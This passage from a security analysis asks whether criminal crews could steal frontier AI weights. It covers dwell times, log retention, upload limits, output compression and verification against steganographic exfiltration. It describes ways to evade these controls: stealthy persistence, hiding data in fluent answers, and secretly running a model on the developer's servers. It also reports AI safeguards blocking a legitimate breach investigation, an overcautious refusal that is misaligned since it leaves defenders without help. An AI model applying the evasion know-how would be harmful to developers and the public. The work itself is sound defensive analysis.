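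A crew probably can't use such a model freely yet, because the public versions have safeguards and the strongest open models are behind. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. If that held for GPT-6.2 Astra, an open model of similar skill would arrive between about March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its analysis doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps.

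The tools criminals already have are less impressive but cheap. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the intruders use software originally built for authorised security testing, which directs an AI model through an attack. They run it on open models, or on closed ones through illegal resellers. The NCSC found that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. They did gain speed, scale and persistence at lower cost.

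That kind of gain helps crews a lot against thousands of poorly defended companies. It may not help much against one developer at SL3, where familiar weaknesses should be rare, until the models available to crews can find new weaknesses.

### Does cheap skill bring stealth?

Most published tests measure a model's ability to break into a network, which is different from its ability to stay unnoticed. AISI has said that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy either, so a model could have solved it even if its activity was very conspicuous.

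The closest thing to a stealth test is a suite of short challenges from the security company Irregular, which includes an evasion category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. That is a generous standard for stealth, because a thief who avoids detection in one attempt out of five is caught in the other four. On the company's hardest test, which involves finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones.

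There are reasons to expect AI to help with stealth eventually. Waiting costs a human crew wages and missed ransoms, while an AI agent can wait for weeks at almost no expense. An agent can also study an unfamiliar network more thoroughly than most affiliates would bother to. But much of the models' success so far seems to come from trial and error, and failures leave traces. If each failed attempt had a 2% chance of raising an alert (an invented figure), fifty failures would have a 64% chance of raising at least one. Repeated attempts make both entry and discovery more likely, which suits an extortion crew much better than a thief who needs to stay hidden for weeks.

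AI has probably done more to weaken the argument that ransomware crews lack the skill to reach the weights than the argument that defenders would notice them on the way. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

### Whether defenders gain as much

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more from AI for now. He argued in September that defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little time if an AI agent crashes a server, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server may stop the business, so somebody has to approve what it does, and that takes time. Software makers had been releasing security fixes at a record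 rate since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks when Chismon made his argument, and the NCSC reported a marked rise two months later.

AI developers are better placed than most defenders because they can test their own networks by attacking them with their strongest models, before anyone else has those models and without the public safeguards. Doing a run like AISI's every night would come to about $61,000 a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, which is trivial for a company of that size. Fixing the weaknesses found is slower and more expensive, especially in an office network with thousands of users and a lot of old software.

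The systems around the weights should be easier to fix, provided the developer has followed the SL3 advice and kept them few and simple. A model can check a small interface far more thoroughly than it can check a whole company's systems. Capable crews will probably still be able to enter the office network, but the boundary around the weights will be much harder to cross. A crew that has bribed an engineer may already be past that boundary, and finding more software flaws does little to stop it.

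## Staying inside without being found

A thief who has reached the weights may still need days or weeks to copy them, especially if the developer has set an upload limit. Published dwell times give some idea of whether an intruder can stay undetected that long, though they range from a few days to more than a year.

Intruders went unnoticed for a median of three days in Sophos's cases. At Mandiant, according to Kutscher, the median was 14 days overall. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities to earn money for the regime. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest stays, an average of 393 days, by a group with suspected links to China. The group used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that let it keep returning.

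| Cases | Dwell time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Victims Sophos was already monitoring | 2 days (median) | Sophos |
| All cases | 3 days (median) | Sophos |
| Victims who called in Sophos's investigators | 5 days (median) | Sophos |
| All cases | 14 days (median) | Kutscher |
| Espionage | 122 days (median) | Kutscher |
| North Korean IT workers | 122 days (median) | Kutscher |
| BRICKSTORM | 393 days (mean) | Yoder and colleagues |

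Some of the gap between Sophos and Mandiant probably comes from their clients, since Sophos was already watching most of its victims' networks when the intruder arrived. The 393-day figure is a mean, which a few very long stays can raise. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, the median would be about 272 days, still more than twice the figure for espionage in general.

By contrast, the IT workers had real accounts and a reason to be on the network, so their 122 days mostly show how long employers took to detect a false identity.

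### What long-stay intruders do differently

Many companies install monitoring software on their laptops and servers to report suspicious behaviour, but it doesn't run on many firewalls, VPN gateways and other specialised devices. The BRICKSTORM group put its backdoors on such devices. Yoder and colleagues point out that companies often have no complete list of these devices, and that their security teams don't monitor them or collect their logs centrally.

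The group also logged in with real employees' credentials, kept spare footholds in case it lost the main one, and in several cases removed its backdoor afterwards. Investigators found no malware samples or control addresses that it had used against more than one victim, so one victim's findings were of little help to the next. In one case, after the victim had begun investigating, the group installed a new backdoor that was set to stay silent for months.

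Extortion crews use some of the same methods. SANS, a security training organisation, describes cases documented by the security company CrowdStrike. In one, intruders touched only one monitored machine during a three-hour attack. In another, a crew spread its ransomware from a webcam. Mandiant sees both criminals and spies using a victim's own software to avoid attention.

The clearer difference is how much ransomware crews reuse their tools. Only five of the 30 tools Sophos saw most often changed from one year to the next. Reuse saves money, but it makes a crew easier to recognise. A crew could use a single large ransom to pay for new malware for each victim, but it has little reason to.

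The BRICKSTORM victims included law firms, software providers and other technology companies, which are more like an AI developer than the small manufacturers in Sophos's data are. The group mostly wanted particular people's email, but in several cases it also took archives of source code. These intrusions are good evidence that an attacker can stay undetected in a technology company's network for a year, but weaker evidence that the company would fail to notice several terabytes leaving.

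### The odds of lasting a month

A median dwell time can be turned into a daily risk. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and half of all intruders are gone after *m* days, then:

daily chance of discovery = 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*)

chance of lasting *n* days = 0.5^(*n*/*m*)

| Median dwell time | Daily chance of discovery | Lasts 7 days | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
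| 3 days | 20.6% | 20% | 0.1% | about one in a billion |
| 14 days | 4.8% | 71% | 23% | 1% |
| 122 days | 0.6% | 96% | 84% | 60% |

On these figures, a typical intruder from Sophos's cases has almost no chance of completing a month-long transfer, while a typical spy would probably manage it. The figures assume that the chance of being found is the same every day. Kutscher gives the full spread of Mandiant's dwell times, so this assumption can be checked.

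| | Constant chance, 14-day median | Mandiant's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over within a week | 29% | 41.5% |
| Longer than 30 days | 23% | 38% |
| Longer than six months | 0.01% | 11.6% |

The constant-chance model greatly underestimates how many intrusions last a long time. It predicts that about one in 8,000 will last more than six months, but more than one in nine do. The daily chance of detection implied by Mandiant's data falls from about 7% in the first week to 2% for the rest of the first month, 0.8% from then until six months, and 0.4% in the six months after that.

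This is probably because Mandiant's cases mix careless intruders with careful ones, not because waiting makes an intruder safer. Defenders find most of the careless ones early (or the intruders announce themselves), and those who remain after a month were probably hard to find from the start. The 14-day median therefore describes neither group well. A crew's estimated chance of lasting a month is nearly zero if it is careless and better than four in five if it is careful.

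The daily risk of detection also depends on how active the intruder is. A backdoor that sits idle for three months gives defenders very little to notice, but those days still count towards dwell time. A thief who spent the same three months copying data would face a higher daily risk than the 0.6% in the table.

### When the crew ends the intrusion itself

The 0.1% figure for a three-day median is calculated as if defenders had ended every intrusion, but the crew ended some of them with a ransom note.

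A rough correction assumes that attackers announced 44% of these intrusions themselves, as they did in Mandiant's ransomware cases, and that the daily chances of announcement and of discovery by others were constant. Defenders and outsiders would then account for 56% of the daily rate at which intrusions came to light. Without the announcements, the median would rise to about 5.4 days (3 ÷ 0.56), and the chance of lasting 30 days to about 2%.

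That is twenty times better for the crew but still very poor. The correction removes only the discoveries made through a ransom note, and still counts those caused by the activity leading up to it. Destroying backups and encrypting servers sets off alerts, and some victims recorded as finding the intrusion themselves may have found their files locked. A crew that didn't plan to encrypt anything would avoid those discoveries too, but nobody has published figures on how many there are.

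Staying quiet may not be enough to keep a crew hidden for long. Among victims who called in Sophos's investigators, the median stay was five days across all cases and six days in those without ransomware. If ransomware were the main reason for short stays, the gap should be larger. The comparison is imperfect because the cases without ransomware include email fraud and data thefts by ransomware groups whose attempts at encryption were blocked. But it suggests that ordinary intruders get caught within about a week for other reasons. Sophos thinks attackers are probably already moving as fast as they can, and that the pressure to outrun defenders may make them noisier than they would like.

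The best evidence on the other side comes from an extortion campaign against users of Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. Ukhanov, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *Oracle E-Business Suite Zero-Day Exploited in Widespread Extortion Campaign*, trace the break-ins to 9 August 2025 at the latest. The extortion emails, from people claiming to belong to the CL0P brand, began on 29 September, up to 51 days after the break-in for the earliest victims. In some cases the intruders had taken a significant amount of data.

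The crew had a good reason to wait: it was exploiting a flaw that Oracle hadn't yet fixed, and one early ransom note could have led to a fix that protected the remaining victims. Ukhanov and colleagues describe the small footprint and delayed notice as a method that CL0P-affiliated groups have used since at least late 2020. So at least some extortionists keep quiet for weeks when it helps them.

The crew also had an easier job than a weight thief would. The Oracle software faced the internet and already held the data they wanted, so they didn't need to spend time moving through the rest of the network. A developer that follows RAND's advice would not keep its weights anywhere so exposed. The theft also went unannounced for at most 51 days, and the crew may have been active in any one network for only a small part of that time.

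### Who notices, and when

The victim's own staff or tools first detected the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% a year earlier. Outsiders such as the police or a security company alerted the victim in 34%, and the attacker did so in 14%. Kutscher reports that intrusions went undetected for a median of nine days when victims found them themselves and seven when the attacker got in touch.

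Notification by outsiders took 25 days. Help Net Security reports this as a jump from 11 days in 2024, but outsiders probably hadn't become much slower. A separate breakdown in Kutscher's report, which excludes attackers' own messages, gives 26 days for outside organisations, the same figure that *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gave for 2024. The 11-day figure appears to combine these notifications with ransom notes, which arrive early.

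An attacker who steals weights secretly would not send the developer a message announcing the theft. Warnings from outsiders might become rarer too, because outsiders often learn of a theft when the data turns up for sale or on a leak site, and a state client would have good reason to keep its copy private. An intelligence service watching the client might still find out, but it might not tell the developer. The developer would therefore have to rely mostly on its own monitoring to detect the theft.

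Victims' own nine-day median covers only the intrusions they detected themselves, so it is less encouraging than its distance from a month suggests. An intrusion that the victim missed and an outsider found on the twenty-fifth day is counted separately, and one that nobody found is not counted at all.

### What a company loses when its logs expire

Logs are a company's record of who connected to what, and when. They cost money to store, so companies delete them after a set time, commonly 90 days. Sophos found that some firewalls keep logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours. Missing logs were the second most common weakness on its list of miscellaneous findings, and the number of cases where a company hadn't kept its logs long enough doubled in a year.

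Intrusions often outlast these retention periods. About 58% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated lasted more than a week, so a seven-day log would have lost the beginning by the time anyone looked. The espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, so more than half outlasted a 90-day log. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year, which would cover about 94% of its cases but not the average BRICKSTORM intrusion.

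Evidence of how an intruder got in is usually the first to disappear. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the BRICKSTORM group had entered because that evidence had expired. A victim in that position can remove the intruder without knowing whether the same way in is still open.

Firewall logs can show how much data left the network and where it went, but only for as long as the logs are kept. Suppose a thief spread the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 evenly over 30 days, or 52 GB a day. On the last day, logs kept for seven days would show 364 GB, less than a quarter of the total. A week later they would show none of it. An investigator who saw only the 364 GB could reasonably conclude that the thief had an incomplete and possibly useless copy of the model, when the copy was complete.

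Mandiant warns that companies without good records may have to assume the worst and disclose it. An AI developer would face the same choice with more at stake, because governments and other developers would want to know whether someone else could now run the model without restrictions.

Intruders also delete logs, so storing them for longer isn't enough. Mandiant advises sending logs immediately to a central store that the intruder doesn't control, and raising an alert if a device unexpectedly stops sending them. Old backups can also help. In several BRICKSTORM cases, investigators found the backdoor only in backups because the intruders had removed it from the live system. These measures are routine and fairly cheap by the standards of a frontier AI company, so this is one of the easier gaps to close.

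Expired logs also distort dwell times. Investigators count from the earliest surviving sign of the intruder, so the recorded dwell time is too short if earlier evidence has been lost. This happens most often with the quietest intruders.

### Thefts that never become cases

Investigators see only the intrusions that somebody discovers, so their data contain too few quiet thefts. A simple formula shows how large that bias could be. If *q* is the true share of criminal intrusions that are quiet, *d*₁ the chance that a quiet one comes to light and *d*₂ the chance that a noisy one does, then:

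quiet share among known cases = *q* × *d*₁ ÷ (*q* × *d*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *d*₂)

Suppose 10% of intrusions are quiet, and 20% of those are discovered, compared with 95% of the noisy ones. Quiet intrusions would then make up only about 2% of known cases, and the published record would understate their share more than fourfold.

The same effect may make defenders' progress over time look greater than it is. Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. Better detection must explain much of that drop, but extortion also grew over the period, and each ransom note adds a case with a short dwell time to the data.

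A second problem is that investigators may not recognise a quiet intruder as a criminal. They often infer motive from behaviour, and a ransom demand is the clearest sign that somebody wanted money. Mandiant saw no attempt to make money in 70% of its investigations. Sophos couldn't attribute 84% of its data-theft cases to any known group, and says investigators often see intruders enter quietly, take data and leave without contacting anyone. Some of these may be extortion cases in which the victim never told Sophos about the demand. Others could be the work of criminals who had a buyer, or of spies. If someone copied an AI developer's weights and left no ransom note, most people would assume a state had done it.

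This argument can't show that quiet crews are common, because detecting no quiet thefts is consistent with any number of them having happened. But spies don't announce themselves either, and Mandiant still finds enough of them to calculate a median. If crews regularly spent months inside networks, investigators should have found some of them too. The only clear example in the cases described here is the North Korean workers, who had been hired by the organizations they were inside.

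The bias therefore removes much of the support for the claim that criminals cannot be quiet, though it provides little evidence that they can. The CL0P campaign refutes the strongest version of that claim, which is that crews lack the discipline to hold back. The weaker version, that few crews could work unnoticed for a month inside a well-defended company, is still more likely than not. But it rests on the lack of known examples, which is weaker evidence than the thousands of fast ransomware cases would suggest, because almost none of those crews were trying to stay.

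A developer can hire a team to break in and try to stay undetected for a month, rather than wait for better crime statistics. Mandiant recommends such tests, including measuring how long the security team takes to notice the intrusion. A few successes prove less than they seem to. If the defenders caught the team in all of ten independent month-long tests, the true chance that such an intruder would last the month could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

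## Moving terabytes out unnoticed

How long a thief has to stay inside depends largely on how fast the weights can leave:

transfer time = size in bits ÷ usable rate

A byte is eight bits, so a 2 TB model, somewhat larger than Kimi K3, is 16 trillion bits. The usable rate is the part of the connection's bandwidth that the thief can get.

| Usable rate | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
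| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 16.4 GB a day | 122 days |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days |
| 1 GB a day | 2,000 days |

### What the size of the file rules out

Sophos found a typical gap of 1.87 hours between data theft and detection. In that time, a one-gigabit connection can carry about 0.84 TB, or 42% of the model. The gap was 2.7 hours a year earlier, according to Sophos (2025), which would allow 1.2 TB. Copying the whole model in 1.87 hours would take 2.4 gigabits per second, and a data centre that serves an AI model to the public has a much faster connection than that. The model's size alone therefore makes a quick theft unlikely over an ordinary office connection, but offers little protection on an uncapped data-centre link.

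A slow theft also remains possible. Intruders in Mandiant's espionage cases stayed a median of 122 days. Moving 2 TB over that period takes about 16 GB a day, or an average of 1.5 megabits per second, which is less than a typical high-definition video stream.

Whether anyone would notice 16 GB a day depends on how much other data is leaving. On a system that should send out almost nothing, it would be obvious. Suppose instead that the system sends customers 1 TB a day, and that the total normally varies by about 50 GB either way (an invented figure). An extra 16 GB would not stand out on any single day. Averaged over 122 days, though, the random variation shrinks to about 4.5 GB, so the extra 16 GB a day should show up clearly.

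Comparing outbound traffic with its average works only if the defender knows what the average should be. Traffic that doubles every two months grows by more than 1% a day, so ordinary growth would hide the theft within two days. Defenders do better to measure traffic from the systems that hold the weights separately from the rest of the company's traffic, and to know the purpose of each flow out of those systems.

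Compression can shrink what a thief has to send, possibly by a large factor. The times in the table are therefore upper estimates, and a developer should set any limit stricter than those times suggest.

### What defenders can look at

Defenders can monitor how much data leaves, where it goes, when it goes and what it contains. The first three are metadata, which defenders can record without reading the data itself. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, makes the same distinction between systems that measure only the amount and rate of communication and systems that collect the content for analysis. Metadata is easier to collect than content and harder to misread, but defenders can't use it to tell whether a gigabyte contains answers to customers or part of the model.

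Time of day is useful for detecting ordinary ransomware crews. Of the 321 attacks whose local starting time Sophos could establish, 37% began between 11pm and 3am, which is only 17% of the day. A large upload from an office network at 2am is therefore worth investigating. Time of day is less useful for servers that answer customers, because customers use them around the clock.

Destination is probably the most useful of the four against a crew in a hurry. Under a rule called default-deny egress, a network refuses every outgoing connection except those to destinations the company has approved. A crew that has rented a server to receive stolen files can't simply connect to it. Provos analysed 70 breaches in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* and concluded that default-deny egress, hardware-backed logins and strict control over which programs can run could together have prevented or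 materially impeded more than 65% of them. That figure doesn't show how much default-deny egress achieves alone.

Data-loss prevention software inspects content at the points where files can leave, such as laptops, email, web gateways and cloud storage. It looks for patterns like the format of a card number, for labels that mark a document as confidential, and for fingerprints of files the company has registered. When something matches, it records the event, warns the user or blocks the transfer.

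Data loss prevention software works better for a customer database than for model weights. Weights contain nothing that resembles a card number. A fingerprint can identify a registered weights file, but only if the data is still in its registered form and the software can read it, and much of the traffic leaving a company is encrypted. A strict rule would also raise many false alarms, because AI researchers routinely move large files of numbers for legitimate reasons. These tools usually run on staff laptops. If a developer follows RAND's advice, the weights are never on those laptops, so the software will mostly catch employees who have already broken the rules.

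In its control *Prevent Exfiltration*, the US standards agency NIST lists several measures besides data-loss prevention, including comparing traffic with its expected volume and type, watching for the regular signals that an infected machine sends to its controller, and disconnecting unneeded outside connections. NIST also asks organisations to run regular exfiltration tests, which would show a developer whether its staff could get out a dummy file the size of its model weights.

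### How an upload limit works

Detection can fail, so it would help to have a control that still works when nobody notices the thief. In February 2024 Ryan Greenblatt proposed one in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood is an AI safety research group). It relies on the size of the weights, so it wouldn't protect emails or source code. The design has five steps:

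1. The developer keeps the weights in an inner data centre, which does nothing except run the model. An outer data centre deals with customers.
2. All data leaving the inner data centre passes through a few cables, and several independent devices count it. The cables themselves are too slow to carry the whole model quickly, in case the counting fails.
3. The developer cuts what it needs to send. Customers' prompts never have to come back out, and the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can usually stay inside.
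4. Software compresses the remaining text before it crosses the boundary.
5. The developer sets the limit just above what is left.

If a model's total lifetime output is smaller than its weights, the limit on outgoing data can be set too low for a complete copy ever to leave over the network. A thief would then have to enter the building and carry the weights out. If the total output is larger, the limit only slows the theft.

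Greenblatt thought the outputs of a developer's best model might be small enough. If a model generated vastly more text than it had learned from, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. He imagined a future 100 TB model writing a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. If compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size.

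The result depends heavily on the compression. In a small experiment, Redwood's Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but he thought 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, the same as the model.

Greenblatt gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing attackers to resort to physical theft. He saw about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and limiting uploads would be a useful layer of defence, though without any strong guarantee. He also wrote that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post. The odds are best read as one informed person's guess from early 2024, and later events give them mixed support.

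### Anthropic's version

The 60% claim has held up well, as a leading developer adopted the idea within about fifteen months. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block a transfer when traffic is unusually high. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

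The full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls this control experimental but describes many of the others as established good practice. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to attacks even before the limits were tight. The report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as continuing work. Exceptions matter a lot for an upload limit because a developer sometimes has to move weights between data centres, and whoever can approve such a move can exceed the limit.

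In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed upload limits first among ten notable controls, saying they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It gave no figure for the limit. The list also includes a rule that stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, which closes a route that might look normal if defenders only measured the volume of outgoing traffic.

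The same controls headed the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the upload limit has a known weakness. Withholding that is reasonable because a thief could use it. But it means the public evidence supports only the claim that Anthropic has a limit, not that the limit is low enough to stop a thief.

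The commentary also reports Anthropic's view that its exposure grows as it adds computing sites whose security varies. An upload limit has to cover all the sites together, because ten sites limited to 100 GB a day each can send out 1 TB a day.

### When the answers are as big as the model

The proposal's weak point is that a popular model produces so much text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Text compression can help secure model weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than what customers need, so on those figures it would delay a thief by about one day.

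A commenter on the post reached similar figures using a different method. Google was processing about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those were output, that is 100 trillion output tokens a month, or about 7 TB a day. The commenter estimated that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB a day and that a model is also 1 to 10 TB in size.

At that rate, Google would have written Greenblatt's book for everyone on Earth in eight months. Google's total covers all its models, though, while his argument was about a developer's best one. He expected the limit to protect cheaper, heavily used models less well. But the strongest models now have many paying customers and are a few terabytes rather than 100, so the 25% claim looks too optimistic for a model on public sale.

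The main reply is that an attacker can't use all of that traffic. If the servers sent out pieces of the model instead of answers, every customer's request would fail, and the developer would know within minutes. Greenblatt argues that an attacker would also struggle to fake a huge number of customers for long, or to hide much data in real answers without making them noticeably worse.

The share of traffic a thief can use matters more than the limit itself. The table assumes a limit of 1 TB a day, a 2 TB model, and a constant daily risk of discovery that gives a median dwell time of 14 days (all of Mandiant's cases) or 122 days (its espionage cases).

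| Share of the limit the thief can use | Time needed | Chance of lasting, 14-day median | Chance of lasting, 122-day median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 days | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 20 days | 37% | 89% |
| 1% | 200 days | 0.005% | 32% |

The constant-risk model understates how many careful intruders last for months, so 0.005% is too low for a crew that has learned to avoid detection. The risk should also rise with the amount of data the thief takes each day, which the model leaves out. Even so, going from 10% to 1% does far more to stop a typical intruder than a typical spy.

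Nobody has published a good estimate of the usable share. One commenter said it depends partly on spare capacity, and Rinberg agreed. A limit has to be higher than average traffic to allow for busy periods. If customers use 1 TB a day and the limit is 1.5 TB, a thief could in principle take the remaining 0.5 TB a day without affecting any customer's answers, and finish in four days. But total traffic would then be 50% above normal and at the limit, which is easy to spot. A limit is therefore much more effective with an alarm set well below it than when nobody monitors the traffic.

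### Making the answers smaller

Developers can also lower the limit by compressing the legitimate text. Rinberg and colleagues place a copy of a small, unimportant language model on each side of the boundary. Both copies make the same predictions about the next word, so the inner side needs to send only enough information to correct them, and it sends less when the predictions are better.

| How the text crosses the boundary | What 1 TB of text becomes | Time to send 2 TB of weights at that limit |
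|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 TB | 2 days |
| Small general model | 180 GB | 11 days |
| Small model adapted to the topic | 90 GB | 22 days |
| Answers rewritten to be as short as possible | 30 GB | 67 days |

The two middle rows come from real chatbot conversations and the last row from mathematics and coding problems, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. A shortened answer also has to remain useful to the customer, whereas the other methods restore the original text word for word.

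The most extreme method works like Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary attempts a problem, asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises it. The large model inside answers each question with one bit. When this works, the text shrinks to 0.06% to 0.4% of its original size. With the outbound limit set to match, sending 2 TB would take about 500 to 3,300 days. However, on the harder test sets the method corrected only 7% to 38% of the problems the small model had got wrong, and Rinberg and colleagues say it isn't ready for production.

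The first two methods seem practical now, though they need extra computing on both sides. They cover only text. Karvonen (2024) noted in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that images and audio would be harder. A developer that generates video from the same data centre would also have to allow for much larger outputs.

### Checking that the answers are answers

Developers can also reduce the thief's share by checking what crosses the boundary. Karvonen suggested in 2024 that a language model could score how predictable outgoing text is. Stolen weights sent in place of answers would look like gibberish and score badly. The filter wouldn't need to be accurate, because the developer could let a small amount of suspicious text through. If 100 MB got through each day, stealing a 2 TB model would take about 55 years.

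That would stop a thief who sends raw data, but not one who hides data inside fluent text, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to detect this, in which a separate, trusted machine reruns some of the requests and compares the results. Models choose their words partly at random, but a computer generates the randomness from a starting number, so anyone with the same model, prompt and starting number should get almost exactly the same answer. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic sometimes change a word, so the method estimates how likely they are to produce each change and flags the improbable ones.

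This limits how much anyone can hide, since normal variation leaves little room for hidden data. If checking reduced the usable share of a 1 TB daily limit to 1%, the thief could take only 10 GB a day and would need 200 days. But the checking machine needs its own copy of the weights, so it must be protected too, and an intruder who controls it can approve anything.

Checks that run every day for months also accumulate false alarms. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 71% chance of at least one in 122 days, and staff who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies statistical methods that keep the overall false-alarm rate from rising, however often the defender looks at the results.

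In October 2026 Anthropic reported a working prototype that checks whether outputs on its live service come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began attaching cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic so that it can detect tampering. The signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless fault, which is modest evidence that the system can detect small irregularities. The prototype isn't yet a control that covers every server. Anthropic says it wants to confirm that nobody is manipulating what its models tell people, as well as to guard against theft.

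### Limits built into the hardware

An intruder who takes over the software that limits how fast data can leave a network may be able to raise the limit. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, wants a limit that no software can change. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave occupies a single building, and the hardware at its boundary physically can't send data faster than a set rate. Transfers too large for that rate have to travel on encrypted storage devices.

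That removes the exceptions that weaken an ordinary limit, but developers often train one model across several sites, which must exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may prove infeasible under their rule and list this among their open questions.

The draft's guidance on NIST's *Prevent Exfiltration* control says that the limit depends on the models being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that developers need other controls where this isn't true. It is more likely to be true for the kind of developer the task force has in mind, one that uses its best model mainly for its own research. Most of the output can then stay inside the enclave, which might send out only a plan for an experiment for a less capable model elsewhere on the network to carry out.

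The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic has tested prototypes of isolated environments and plans to run some of its models in them soon, but in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. For now, a thief is more likely to face software limits and monitoring than an isolated network.

### Stopping a hurried crew and a patient one

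The controls work against different kinds of thief. These ratings are judgements and assume the developer has set up each control properly.

| Control | Crew that copies everything at once | Thief who spreads the copy over months |
|---|---|---|
| Approved destinations only | Strong | Moderate |
| Alarm on unusual volume | Strong, if it blocks automatically | Weak, unless it tracks long-term totals |
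| Data-loss prevention | Weak for weights | Weak for weights |
| Upload limit of 1 TB a day | Strong | Weak without other controls |
| Upload limit of 10 GB a day | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Verification of outputs | Little needed | Strong, if the checker is secure |

Even a loose limit of 1 TB a day on outbound data defeats the usual smash-and-grab. A crew that triggers an alarm after 1.87 hours has at most 78 GB, about 4% of a 2 TB model, which wouldn't sell for much. But a crew that lasted three days, the median dwell time in Sophos's cases, could in principle take 3 TB. The limit therefore works only if defenders notice within hours or keep most of the traffic out of the thief's reach.

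Detecting a breach usually takes longer than containing it. The August commentary describes an incident in April 2026 in which contractors at outside vendors obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors never reached the weights. A limit of 1 TB a day on outbound data would let out 63 GB in 90 minutes, but 14 TB in two weeks.

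Investigators also need tools they can rely on during an attack. Provos describes a July breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an AI agent carried out the attack at machine speed. When the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work. It finished the analysis in hours with an open model that it ran itself. A developer that first discovered this problem during a theft could lose much of the extra time its upload limit had given it.

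A patient crew would have to restrict how much data it sent out every day for months, and it would probably fail or give up if the developer set a low limit on outgoing data and checked outputs. It might do better to leave the weights in place and secretly run the model on the developer's own servers. Greenblatt thinks this would probably do considerably less harm than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems. He guesses that a developer could make it hard to do this without someone eventually noticing.

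The remaining route is to carry the weights out of the building. At a limit of 10 GB a day, sending out 2 TB would take 200 days, but a drive that holds 2 TB fits in a pocket. Greenblatt's design includes searching everyone who leaves the building, and he counts it as a success if thieves have to attempt physical theft. RAND's experts rated crews furthest behind states on steps that include getting past a building's access controls and placing an agent on the staff, so a low enough limit would push thieves towards the methods that crews are worst at.

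## What criminal groups have taken, and how quietly

Criminals broke into several AI companies in 2026 and took code, credentials and customer data. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public evidence that any criminal group has taken the weights of a closed frontier model. The public cases need careful reading because most of the information comes from the criminals, who may exaggerate what they took to look dangerous, or from the victims, who may understate it to look safe.

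### Two breaches at Fireworks

Fireworks runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered a breach on 6 October and hired Unit 42 to investigate. The investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, which stole account and billing information from a limited number of customers. It also stole "secrets", the digital keys that let people and programs log in to a service.

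Less than three weeks later, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Within a day they had used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program on them. They got invoices, payment history, datasets and other AI-related data.

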